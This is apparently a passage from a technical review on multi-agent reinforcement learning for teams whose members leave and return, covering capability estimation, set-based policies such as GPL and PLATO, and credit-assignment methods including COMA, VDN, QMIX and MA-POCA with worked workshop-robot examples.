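A teammate may also lose only some of its abilities. A robot with a broken gripper can't carry plates but can still deliver messages, so the others need to take over only part of its role. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, introduced a method for estimating what a partner can and can't do. It describes the partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as chopping vegetables or handling a particular plate. After each task, the agent updates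 its estimate:

1. It draws 500 possible lists of capabilities.
2. For each list, it plans how the pair would have done the task if that list were correct.
3. It keeps the lists whose plans closely resemble what actually happened.
4. It pools these with the lists it kept after earlier tasks, and credits the partner with each capability that appears in more than half of them.

The agent then uses the estimate to plan the next task, even if it differs from the last. In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimate was almost perfect after five tasks. At first, the partner had to correct about 75% of the agent's actions. The share fell below 30% with a fairly capable partner and below 5% with a very limited one.

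The results in Overcooked were less encouraging. After five tasks, the agent still had about two of the ten capabilities wrong. It assigned its partner far fewer impossible actions, but for two of the three types of partner the number of corrections hardly changed. There are many equally good ways to divide the cooking, so an agent can know its partner's capabilities and still not know which actions it will take. The same problem affects takeovers, because two agents may both know that a teammate can no longer chop and still both go to the chopping board.

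Human partners made the estimation harder. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 people and found that players often didn't follow the single plan the agent expected. A modified version that compares each game with up to 50 plans got 27–39% of capabilities wrong, while the original got 46–75% wrong.

The researchers also changed a simulated partner's capabilities once, after five tasks, restoring some and removing others. The agent's estimate adapted until it was wrong about roughly 10% of the capabilities. The change resembles a partial recovery more than an absence, because the partner kept working. The method updates only between tasks, so it would miss a teammate that left and returned during one. It also assumes that the partner can correct the agent whenever their plans conflict, which an absent partner can't do. Because the method never discards its old lists, the estimate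 should adapt more slowly the longer the pair has worked together.

### Calling a teammate back

Young children often try to get an absent partner to return. In *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) had 32 children aged 18 or 24 months work with an adult on tasks that required two people, such as pulling both ends of a tube to open it. Partway through, the adult stopped for 15 seconds, looked at the child and ignored any appeal. Every child tried at least once to bring him back by pointing, speaking or moving the equipment towards him. Among the two-year-olds, trying to bring him back was the main response in 38% of interruptions, compared with 22% for waiting, 22% for trying alone and 17% for abandoning the task. Three young chimpanzees did similar tasks with a familiar caretaker, and none visibly tried to re-engage her in 22 interruptions.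 The researchers interpret the children's behaviour as evidence of a shared goal, but acknowledge that a child might treat the adult as a tool that has stopped working. The comparison between species is weaker because it involves only three chimpanzees and the researchers could not reliably record where the animals looked.

The learned teams in the experiments above had no real equivalent. Findik and colleagues' agents could push an immobile teammate, but the teammate could not choose to start moving again. Pina and De Silva's agents exchanged messages, but the faulty agent acted at random regardless of the messages it received.

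Agents would learn to call a teammate back only if calls sometimes worked during training. If the teammate always returned after a fixed time, as the adult did, calling would earn no extra reward. Training should also include cases where calling is a mistake. For example, a robot called back with a half-charged battery may soon have to leave again.

### Giving the work back

None of these experiments tested whether a returning teammate gets its work back. Parker's missing robot never came back, the immobile agents in Findik and colleagues' experiments never recovered, and the children's adult partner returned to a task that nobody could have finished without him. But the workshop example and the rules of ALLIANCE show where problems are likely.

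It may be better not to give the work back. When the second workshop robot returns, the pair can keep working flexibly and earn 8 per block, or change back to their old roles, losing 10 once and then earning 10 per block. Changing back is better only if both robots stay for more than five blocks. If the second robot will then leave for long enough to require another takeover, the pair will lose another 10, so both must stay for more than ten blocks. A robot that comes and goes every few blocks should therefore return to a shared role rather than its old one.

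ALLIANCE robots would often swap roles when one leaves and comes back. Suppose a robot leaves while unloading a truck, a teammate takes over, and the first robot then returns. When the returning robot first hears that its teammate is unloading, its motivation for that task drops to zero and then grows slowly, so it is likely to find other work. This avoids duplication, but the better unloader may end up doing something else.

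The same rules could cause duplicated work if the robot returns before anyone has replaced it. A robot's announcement that it is doing a task resets its teammates' motivation to take over that task only the first time. Parker designed it this way so that a failing robot could not hold up a task forever by repeatedly announcing it. But the motivation also doesn't reset when a healthy robot resumes its work after a break, so an impatient teammate may start the same task. A message that distinguishes "I am back" from "I am still trying" would help, provided the robot can tell which is true.

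In a narrow workspace, the two robots may also get in each other's way. If each independently picks one of two stations at random, they choose the same one half the time. They can avoid this with a fixed convention in which the returning robot goes to its own station and the other robot leaves as soon as it sees the first one coming. Agents are unlikely to learn this convention unless teammates also return during training.

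The returning agent may also have outdated information. It may remember an item as half-finished and try to finish it after its teammate has already done so. In Fan and colleagues' relay, an arm that had been held still would sometimes grasp the shoe again after passing it on. Parker's proof that an ALLIANCE team will finish its mission unless a robot fails assumes that robots never add to the remaining work, which rules out such setbacks.

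A returning agent can reduce this risk by checking the situation before it acts. Suppose a check takes two steps, and acting on outdated information wastes ten. Checking is worthwhile if there is more than a 20% chance that something important has changed. If that chance is 2% for each step the agent is away, it should check after any absence of 12 steps or more.

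## Can one policy serve a team whose membership keeps changing?

One policy can keep choosing actions as teammates come and go if its network accepts any number of them. Many networks accept only a fixed number, so an agent using one cannot act after a teammate leaves. Researchers have largely solved this problem, but the quality of the actions still depends on training, and most tests so far cover only absences that show up directly in the network's input.

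### One slot per teammate

The first layer of a standard neural network multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of learned weights, with one column for each number. If an agent's input contains two coordinates for each member of a team of four, including itself, the list has eight numbers and the table has eight columns. When a teammate leaves, only six numbers remain and the multiplication is undefined.

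Padding puts a placeholder value in the network's input where an absent teammate's data would go. In *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2021) compared their method with ordinary networks whose empty slots were filled with −1. They gave each arriving teammate a random free slot, which it kept until it left, because they trained with at most three agents and tested with up to five. With fixed slots, two of the four teammate slots would have held only −1 throughout training, and the network would have learned nothing about real teammates there.

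Masking also makes the network ignore an empty slot, so the placeholder cannot affect the output. Both methods require the maximum team size to be fixed in advance. That limit is harmless when a known team only loses members temporarily, because the team never exceeds its full size. A bigger drawback is that each slot has its own weights. What the network learns about a teammate in one slot does not carry over to the others, and four slots can be full or empty in 16 patterns.

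### Treating teammates as a set

A set-based network applies the same small network to every teammate, then combines the results with an operation, such as a sum or an average, that works for any number of teammates in any order. Graph neural networks do this with a node for each agent and links that carry information between nodes.

Attention is a weighted average whose weights depend on the situation. The network gives teammate j a score eⱼ, and the teammate's weight is exp(eⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(e) over everyone present. Suppose an agent gives its teammates A, B and C the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they stand 2, 6 and 10 metres along a corridor:

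| | A | B | C | Weighted average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All present | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 4.8 m |
| A absent | – | 0.60 | 0.40 | 7.6 m |
| B absent | 0.71 | – | 0.29 | 4.3 m |
| C absent | 0.63 | 0.38 | – | 3.5 m |

Suppose an agent gives teammates A, B and C attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When A leaves, the other two weights double to 0.6 and 0.4 so that they again add up to 1, and B still has one and a half times the weight of C. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ratio is preserved for any team size with the kind of attention it analyses. Each teammate's score depends only on that teammate's features and those of the deciding agent, so a departure cannot by itself change the ratio between the remaining teammates. The ratio changes only when those features do, for example because an agent moves.

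The network therefore has a valid input and will produce an action, but 7.6 may not lead to a sensible one. If B is the only teammate that can do A's job, B now matters far more than C, but its weight relative to C hasn't changed. Later layers have to compensate for this, and they can do so only if they learned to during training.

An average also doesn't show how many teammates are present. If A, B and C had identical features, the average would be the same with all three present as with only one. This is a serious weakness in a task like Eck and colleagues' firefighting problem, where a fire shrinks only if enough agents fight it. A sum, by contrast, changes whenever one of several identical teammates leaves.

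### Graph-based Policy Learning

Rahman and colleagues designed Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) for open ad hoc teamwork, in which one learning agent cooperates with unfamiliar teammates that may enter or leave at any time. The learner sees the whole state and everyone's past actions. At each step it does the following:

1. It infers a type for each agent. A recurrent network, which has a memory, condenses the agent's behaviour so far into a vector. GPL deletes this memory when a teammate leaves and gives every arrival a blank one.
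2. It predicts what each teammate will do. A graph network turns the types into a probability q(aⱼ) for every action aⱼ of teammate j.
3. It estimates the value of combinations of actions, as a sum of individual and pairwise terms.
4. It averages these values over the predicted actions and picks its own best action.

In step 3, the learner's expected future reward after joint action a in state s is

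Q(s, a) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σⱼₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ),

where every term also depends on the state. With i as the learner, and j and k as teammates, step 4 gives

Q̄(aᵢ) = Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σⱼ E[Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)] + Σⱼₖ E[Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ)],

where E is the average under the predicted probabilities. If a teammate leaves, its terms drop out and the rest of the formula still works.

Wolfpack, one of the test games, illustrates how this affects a decision. Hunters capture prey when at least two of them stand next to it. Each captor earns twice the number of hunters in the pack, while a hunter standing next to the prey alone loses 0.5. Suppose a hunter has one teammate and only immediate reward counts. If GPL has learned an individual term of −0.5 for stepping up to the prey and a pairwise term of 4.5 for both stepping up, a joint capture is worth 4. Waiting is worth 0.

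| Teammate | Predicted chance that it steps up | Value of stepping up |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Present but idle | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Absent | – | −0.5 |

The learner steps up only in the first case. The moment its teammate leaves, it stops counting on help.

The pairwise form also saves computation. Four teammates with five actions each can act in 625 combinations, but the formula needs only about 170 terms for each action of the learner. However, it cannot represent every task exactly. For example, if a job has value only when three agents do it together, no sum of pairwise terms can reproduce that value. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption can reduce returns for some reward functions.

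### Teammates who leave and come back

GPL's tests include what most of the experiments discussed so far lack, namely teammates that repeatedly leave and return during the task:

| Game | Time present | Time away | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfpack | 25–35 steps | 15–25 steps | 200 steps |
| Level-based foraging | 15–25 steps | 10–20 steps | Up to 50 steps |
| FortAttack | Until shot | Up to 80 steps | Up to 200 steps |

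In level-based foraging, agents collect objects, and they can lift an object only if their combined levels are at least the object's level. In FortAttack, the learner and other defenders guard a fort against attackers. In Wolfpack, one stay plus one absence lasts 50 steps on average, so a teammate can leave about four times in one episode.

Training used teams of at most three and testing teams of up to five, with the limit in FortAttack applying to each side. These are the average test scores:

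| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL, soft policy iteration | 2.40 | 37.6 | 16.8 |
| GPL, Q-learning | 2.32 | 36.4 | 14.2 |
| Graph network | 2.07 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Graph network with predicted actions as input | 1.80 | 30.9 | 8.1 |
| Padded network | 1.41 | 20.6 | −3.5 |
| Padded network with predicted actions as input | 1.22 | 14.2 | −3.5 |
| MADDPG | 0.91 | 19.2 | −4.8 |
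| DGN | 0.64 | 2.2 | −6.0 |

In Wolfpack, the plain graph network scored less than half as much as the padded one. Accepting any number of teammates is evidently not enough to cooperate well with them. GPL did better than a graph network that received the same predictions as extra inputs, so how GPL averages over those predictions seems to matter.

Some of the comparisons are uneven. MADDPG and DGN trained whole teams together but were then paired with unfamiliar teammates, so their low scores reflect this as well as changing membership. In FortAttack, the researchers could not get the padded network to learn at any size they tried, and eventually chose settings that worked for GPL.

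In FortAttack, GPL's value model credits every defender's shots, so the learner could discover by watching its teammates that shooting is rewarded. An ordinary learner had to hit an attacker itself to discover this. An agent with a model like GPL's might therefore know the value of a teammate's job before taking it over, though the experiment did not test this.

Each time a teammate came back, the simulator redrew its type from the available types, so GPL lost nothing useful by deleting the vector it had stored for that teammate. In a workshop where the same robot returns from charging, the deletion would force the other robot to learn its behaviour again. Saving the vector until the robot returned would avoid this. The scores cover whole episodes, so they do not separate the reward lost during an absence from the reward lost after a return.

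A learner with a limited view must also judge whether a teammate it cannot see is still there. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) extended GPL to this case and compared several ways of tracking what the learner cannot see. Particle methods, which maintain many guesses about the hidden situation, were significantly better at representing whether unseen teammates existed. But autoencoders, which compress the observations into a vector, earned more reward because they represented the state and the teammates' actions more accurately.

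### A new theory and more than one learner

*Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives GPL's sum of terms a theoretical basis. It treats the team as a coalition and each pairwise term as the benefit two agents gain from working together. Its method, CIAO, requires the pairwise terms to be symmetric and never negative, and adds a penalty that keeps the individual terms in balance. One version, CIAO-C, links every pair of agents, while the other, CIAO-S, links the learner to each teammate but not the teammates to each other.

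After training with at most three agents, CIAO-C beat GPL in most tests with up to five and up to nine agents. CIAO-S seemed to do better in the smaller teams, and it handled new types of teammate better. Forcing the pairwise terms to be negative instead reduced performance markedly.

The theory covers departures but not returns, because its main equation excludes every step at which an agent joins. In practice, with up to five agents, training on all steps worked about as well as training without those steps. The researchers attribute this to how rarely agents join. These steps can still be important, though, because every hand-back begins with a teammate joining.

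GPL and CIAO each control a single agent. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) uses a small game to show why copying such an agent is not enough. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. An outside player chooses 1 a third of the time. If the other two independently follow the same rule, the team wins at most 4/9 (44%) of the time. If one of them always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins 2/3 of the time. The same 44% limit applies when exactly one of three identical agents has to take over and they can't communicate.

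The POAM method trains several agents together. Each agent learns to summarise its teammates by predicting what they observe and do, and bases its actions on that summary. In simulated particle and StarCraft tasks, POAM usually learned faster and got higher rewards than the methods the experimenters compared it with. But they drew each team at the start of an episode and kept it until the end, so no teammate left during a task.

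### Firefighters who run out of suppressant

PLATO, from July 2026, trains every agent in the team and lets the tasks change as well as the membership. It simulates firefighters at fixed positions on a grid, who leave to refill when they run out of suppressant and can later return. Each firefighter summarises the team by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of its members' features. The firefighter then scores every current fire against this summary and chooses either one of the fires or to do nothing. An appendix analyses a version that uses attention over teammates instead of the four statistics.

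In the most demanding set-up, fires spread, new ones break out at random, and an attempt to refill succeeds with probability 0.6 per step. These are average rewards per episode of 100 steps:

| Trained on | Tested on | PLATO | Best other learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid | 3 × 3 grid | 80.5 | 47.2 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 × 4 grid | 149.4 | 74.4 |
| 2 × 3 grid | 3 × 3 grid | 5.0 | 27.2 |
| 2 × 3 grid | 4 × 4 grid | 13.7 | 48.7 |

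PLATO was far ahead on familiar grids. Its network also ran unchanged on larger grids, but it chose poorly on them after training on the smallest grid. It did lead on a 5 × 5 grid after training on 3 × 3. Adding a memory to the network raised the two low scores to 18.5 and 38.0 but made no significant difference on familiar grids.

These figures provide little evidence about long absences, because a firefighter has a 0.6 chance of refilling at each step and so is away for only about 1.7 steps on average. Fires and team members also change together, so the scores do not isolate the effect of losing a teammate.

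Saleh Abadi and colleagues use a hypothetical example to explain how their policy responds to a departure. Three firefighters attack a large fire that needs all of them, while two small fires need one each. One firefighter runs out of suppressant and leaves. The team summary changes immediately, the joint attack ends, and the remaining two may each turn to a small fire. If the third returns, the policy uses that firefighter's current features to include it again, without any record of its absence.

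Abandoning the large fire is sensible if the third firefighter will be gone for long, but if it will be back in two steps, the others might do better to stay. The policy has no memory, so it responds the same way whether a teammate left a moment ago or long ago, unless something else in its observations differs. It therefore could not follow a rule such as "wait two blocks, then take over", which requires an agent to know when the absence began.

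### A carrier lets go

The simulated table carriers in *One Policy, Many Bodies*, from November 2026, had even less preparation for a departure. They trained in teams of two to four whose members stayed the same for the whole episode. No carrier falls in either of two demonstrations where the team changes during the carry. In the first, one of five carriers lets go of the table after 6.7 seconds, and the other four set it down at the target at about 17 seconds. In the second, a fourth carrier joins three others.

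These are two single episodes, with no success rate for teams whose membership changes. The method's success rates of 94.5% with four carriers and 87.8% with eight come from teams with fixed membership. The carrier that left did not return, and its departure accommodated the rest of the team because the same policy controlled it and gave it a goal elsewhere.

A separate calculation also helped the remaining carriers divide up the work. It assigns each carrier currently on the team a place on the table's edge according to its physical abilities, and when the fifth carrier left, it redistributed that carrier's place among the others. Retraining the policy without the influence of these assignments reduced average success in unchanging teams from 93.0% to 84.2%. A team without such a calculation would have to learn the reallocation itself.

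### An idle teammate is still in the input

GPL, PLATO and the table carriers all depend on the simulator to remove a departed agent from the input, so every absence here is visible except in the tests with a limited view. If A stood idle in the corridor instead of leaving, it would remain in the input, and if its features stayed the same, it would keep its weight of 0.5.

GPL is best suited to handle this because it predicts what each teammate will do. In the Wolfpack example, a predicted chance of 0.1 that the teammate steps up is enough to make the learner wait. But the model has to learn that a teammate which has been hunting can stop, and in GPL's tests each teammate keeps the same type for as long as it is present. PLATO's standard version has no memory, so it can't detect that a firefighter has done nothing for ten steps. The table carriers do see their teammates' recent movements,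 but the calculation would still reserve a place at the table for a teammate that had stopped.

A detector could handle silent absences by removing a teammate from the policy's list once that teammate appears to have stopped. But a robot that has broken down in a narrow passage is still an obstacle, so it would be safer to keep it in the policy's input as an object to avoid, even after removing it from the list.

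## Who gets the credit when a teammate was away?

In ordinary training, every member of the team gets the same credit, including one that was away. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent and each action contributed to the team reward. An absence can distort this. The learning algorithm may compare the reward with what a full team would have earned, or it may credit the absent agent with work it did not do. Established methods avoid most of these errors if their input shows who is away. Actions an agent took before it left are harder to credit, and researchers have hardly tested the methods on agents that return.

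### Comparing the reward with the wrong forecast

In the workshop with two stations, suppose that the first robot is charging while the second is still learning what to do. In half of the blocks the second robot covers both stations and the team earns 5. In the other half it waits at its own station and the team earns nothing. To keep the numbers simple, ignore the changeover and look at one block at a time. The algorithm scores each action by its advantage, which is the reward minus the critic's forecast:

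| Critic's forecast | Advantage of covering | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10, because its input does not show the absence | −5 | −10 |
| 2.5, the average with one robot away | +2.5 | −2.5 |

Covering looks like a mistake with the first critic, but this does less harm than it seems to, because waiting still looks 5 worse than covering, just as it does with the second critic. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) prove in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that subtracting a forecast leaves the average policy update unchanged, as long as the forecast does not depend on the agent's own action.

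The same is true in the workshop example. Suppose one adjustable number in the policy sets the odds of covering. When both actions are equally likely, the standard update changes this number by half the advantage after covering, and by minus half the advantage after waiting. With the first critic, the two updates are −2.5 and +5. With the second, both are +1.25. The average is +1.25 with either critic, but the first critic causes an update in the wrong direction half the time. Averaging out these errors takes many examples, which are scarce if absences are rare.

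The proof covers only the forecast that the algorithm subtracts. Many algorithms also use the critic to estimate rewards beyond the next few steps. If those estimates are too high after one action but not after another, learning is biased as well as noisy.

The absent robot also receives the shared reward, so it gets an advantage of +2.5 whenever its teammate covers. If the training program treats charging as an action the robot chose, this makes idling more likely. When the teammate waits, idling gets −2.5, so the two cancel out as long as the forecast is accurate. But if the teammate improves and covers in 80% of blocks, the team averages 4. A critic that still forecasts 2.5 then gives idling an average advantage of +1.5, which credits the absent robot's idling for its teammate's improvement.

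A simple safeguard is to make the null action the only one available during an absence. The policy then has no choice to make, so the update is zero. The StarCraft tasks do this for dead units, according to *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020).

MAPPO uses a shared advantage of this kind. It measures how good the team's joint action was, but not what each agent contributed (Zhao and Xie, 2025, *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

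### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Difference rewards, an idea from around 2000, compare the team reward with what the team would have earned if one agent had done something else:

Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)),

where a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions and cᵢ is a default action for agent i. If the default is to do nothing, the robot that covers both stations gets 5 − 0 = 5. The absent robot was already doing nothing, so it gets 5 − 5 = 0, as it should.

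The result depends heavily on the default. Suppose the default is for a robot to work at its own station, and the team would earn 8 if one robot did that while the other covered both stations. The absent robot then gets 5 − 8 = −3 for charging, although it could not have worked. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes choosing the default as a general difficulty and adds that the method needs either the complete reward function or a simulator that researchers can reset.

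Current work on teams of language models calculates an agent's credit by considering how the team would do without it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) subtracts the reward the team would get without the agent from the team's actual reward. It does this for every agent except the one that writes the final answer, since without that agent there would be nothing to score. Two specialised workshop robots pose a similar problem. Removing either one reduces the reward from 10 to 0, so each gets a credit of 10, and their combined credit is twice what the team earned.

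COMA, the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, needs neither a default action nor a simulator. It compares an action with the average of everything the agent might have done:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′)),

where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions a′ and Q is a critic that forecasts team reward from the state and everyone's actions. For the robot that covers, the advantage is 5 − (½ × 5 + ½ × 0) = 2.5. If the absent robot's only available action is the null action, its advantage is 5 − 5 = 0.

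COMA can assign the wrong credit if the absent robot's policy still gives probability to other actions. Suppose the policy gives working a 90% chance, and the critic predicts a value of 8 for it because it had no training examples of a charging robot working. The average is then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7, so the absent robot gets a credit of 5 − 7.7 = −2.7 even though it could not work. One benefit of COMA here is that its critic receives the teammates' actions, so a null action shows that a teammate is idle at that step, though not for how long.

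Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles with teams of three to five units, some of which die along the way. These are the average win rates on four maps, compared with a version that had the same kind of central critic but subtracted one common forecast for all agents:

| Team | COMA | Common forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87% | 83% |
| 5 marines | 81% | 71% |
| 5 wraiths | 82% | 76% |
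| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47% | 39% |

COMA's counterfactual comparison seems to help, but these battles did not test temporary absence because lost agents never returned. COMA also soon lost its lead to methods that learn a separate value for each agent's actions, which won far more often in tests by Rashid and colleagues on 14 StarCraft maps.

COMA considers one agent at a time, which can be misleading when several agents have to act together. Zhao and Xie's method, MACA, also averages out the actions of the whole team and of a group of closely related agents, then combines the three comparisons. It outperformed earlier methods in StarCraft, but like COMA it assumes a fixed set of agents.

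### Giving each agent its own value

Value decomposition avoids explicit comparisons. VDN, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced, represents the team's expected reward as a sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q̃₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q̃ₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

Each term depends only on one agent's history and action, and the network learns all the terms from the team reward. After training, each agent picks the action that maximizes its own term.

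While the first robot is away, the terms have to satisfy two equations:

- Q̃₁(null) + Q̃₂(cover) = 5
- Q̃₁(null) + Q̃₂(wait) = 0

The second robot's value for covering must therefore be 5 higher than its value for waiting, so it correctly prefers covering. The absent robot's value could be anything, so it is not a meaningful measure of that robot's contribution. If it is 0, the second robot's values for covering and waiting are 5 and 0, and if it is 2.5, they are 2.5 and −2.5.

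A silent absence causes a more serious problem, because the second robot's history may look the same whether or not its teammate is working. With one value for each action, VDN can only learn an average over the two cases. By the earlier calculation, the robot never covers if its teammate is away in fewer than 2/7 of blocks, and always covers if the share is higher. When the robot can see the absence, VDN can learn separate values for each case, which removes the problem.

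QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network that can combine the agents' values in more complicated ways, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the total (∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0). During training, other networks compute the mixing weights from the full state. If the state shows that a robot is away, QMIX can lower its forecast for the whole team, so it need not compare 5 with 10. But the restriction prevents it from reversing the second robot's ranking of its own actions. If the absence is silent, that robot still has the same preference whether its teammate is working or away. This would be true under any method, because a robot cannot act differently in two situations that it cannot tell apart.

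Adding up agents' separate values can make a task that needs everyone look less valuable than it is. Rashid and colleagues show this in a small game where the first agent chooses between a safe option, which always pays 7, and a joint task, which pays 8 if both agents do their part and at most 1 otherwise. VDN, which adds the separate values, valued the joint task at 6.51 and took the safe 7. QMIX, which combines them with a mixing network, learned the correct value of 8.

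| Method | Credit for covering | Credit for being away | What it assumes about who is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | +2.5 | +2.5 | The critic's input shows the absence |
| Difference reward | 5 | 0 | Being away is the same as the default action |
| COMA | +2.5 | 0 | The absent agent has only the null action |
| VDN | 5 more than waiting | Arbitrary | Every agent has a term at every step |
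| QMIX | More than waiting | Arbitrary | As VDN, and the training state shows the absence |

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods for teams of language models, suggests four questions for choosing a credit method. The first is whether the set of agents changes while the system is running.

### Lazy agents

Poor credit assignment can also produce an agent that is present but does nothing. Sunehag and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem and illustrate it with two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. Once one becomes the better scorer, the team scores fewer goals on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot, gets no practice and never catches up.

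The researchers compared their method, VDN, with others on seven two-player tasks. VDN did much better than a single learner controlling both agents, and better than two agents learning independently from the team reward. But in one task, where two agents had to fetch objects through a single narrow corridor, a lazy agent still appeared unless the two shared their network weights. A shared network learns from both agents' experience, so neither falls behind for lack of practice.

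Absences could cause laziness in the same way. Suppose the first workshop robot returns from a long break with little experience, and the second has learned to cover both stations. If the first robot's clumsy attempts to help cut the team's output from 5 to 3, it may learn to idle, even though an experienced pair could produce 10. None of the experiments on lazy agents included absences, so this is only a prediction.

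Laziness persists in current systems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied two agents that run on the same language model with different instructions. One plans how to solve a mathematics problem, and the other carries out the plan. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one of that agent's turns and recorded how much the next turn changed. After joint training, the agent that carried out the plan had much less influence than the planner, and often left its turn blank or summarised what the planner had written. Sharing a network therefore did not prevent laziness. The pair's score on 500 problems went from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it, a difference of only three problems, so the measured influence is better evidence of laziness than the score.

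Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns. If conversations of two and four turns both reach the right answer, each turn of the shorter one counts for twice as much, other things being equal. Conversations with a lazy partner tended to be shorter. Removing the division helped but did not eliminate laziness. The full method, which also rewards influential turns, reached 78.4%. Laziness can therefore have causes other than the algorithm dividing credit badly between agents.

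### Rewards that arrive after an agent has left

An agent's last actions before leaving may produce a reward only after it has left. Suppose the first workshop robot can use its last block to stock the second station with half-finished items. This earns nothing immediately, but in the next block its teammate earns 10 instead of 0. If the robot's training record ends when it leaves, stocking and not stocking both appear to earn 0, so training does not favor stocking.

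Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, named this the posthumous credit assignment problem. They studied agents that leave for good, including some that have to sacrifice themselves for the team.

The usual solution is an absorbing state, a special observation that stands in for an agent that has left. The agent stays in that state until the episode ends, and its actions have no effect. Its record continues, so later team rewards can count towards its earlier actions. The number of agents also stays constant, as standard algorithms require.

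Cohen and colleagues argue that absorbing states slow learning, and demonstrate this with an arithmetic task. A network had to calculate the average of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with zeros filling the empty places. For the numbers 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and seven zeros, the right answer is 0.5, but the average of all ten places is 0.15. The network had to work out how many places held real numbers and adjust the result. An ordinary network took longer to learn this when more places could be empty. A network with attention, which received only the real numbers, learned faster and coped better with varying amounts of input. The task was much easier for the ordinary network when the number of empty places was always the same. Temporary absences resemble the harder version, because the number of missing agents keeps changing.

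The placeholder also has to be distinguishable from real data. When the empty places were filled with 0.4, the ordinary network could not solve the task, because 0.4 could also be one of the real numbers.

MA-POCA, the method that Cohen and colleagues propose, does without absorbing states. Its critic applies attention to the observations of active agents only, much as some acting policies do. For an action at step t, the learning target is

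rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(agents active at step t + n),

and the method averages such targets over different values of n. The agents active at step t + n need not be the same as those at step t, so the team's later success counts towards the last action of an agent that has since left. In the workshop, without discounting, the target is 10 if the robot stocked the station and 0 if it did not. A second network forecasts the reward from the agent's observation and its teammates' observations and actions, but without the agent's own action. If the robot stocks the station half of the time, the forecast is 5 and the advantages are +5 and −5.

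The researchers compared MA-POCA with a version of COMA that used absorbing states, and with PPO, an algorithm in which each agent learns alone. They ran each method ten times on four tasks:

| Task | Who leaves or joins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Push blocks: up to three agents push a block together | Nobody | MA-POCA slightly faster than COMA |
| Spread out: agents cover targets without colliding | Nobody | MA-POCA slightly faster than COMA |
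| Baton pass: an agent collects food, then presses a button that creates the next agent | New agents join | MA-POCA clearly better than COMA |
| Dungeon escape: one of five agents dies to obtain a key for the rest | Agents die | MA-POCA clearly better than COMA |

PPO found a poor solution in every task. In the dungeon, its agents escaped only about half the time, when one happened to run into the dragon that held the key. With further training, they learned to avoid that dragon because the agent that killed it never saw the reward. COMA eventually learned the best strategy, so absorbing states slowed learning but didn't prevent it.

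Removing absorbing states may not explain all of MA-POCA's lead. It also learned slightly faster in the two tasks where nobody left, perhaps because attention gives the same result whatever order the agents are listed in. Testing an attention critic that still received absorbing states would separate the two effects.

### When the agent comes back

If an agent returns, it can experience later rewards itself, but the algorithm must still account for the gap in its record. Suppose the first robot leaves for three blocks while its teammate covers both stations and earns 5 per block. After that, the pair earns 10 per block indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9 per block, the future is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 at the moment of return. The algorithm could handle the gap in three ways:

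| Treatment of the gap | Value of everything after the robot's last block |
|---|---|
| Count every block | 77.8 |
| Join the last block before the gap to the first one after it | 90 |
| End the robot's record when it leaves | 0 |

The first figure is correct. It is the sum 0.9 × 5 + 0.9² × 5 + 0.9³ × 5 + 0.9⁴ × 100. If the robot had stayed, the future would have been worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, so leaving loses the team 12.2. The second treatment leaves out this loss, so a robot that learned from it would charge too readily. The third makes leaving look far worse than it is, which could teach a robot to keep working until its battery is empty.

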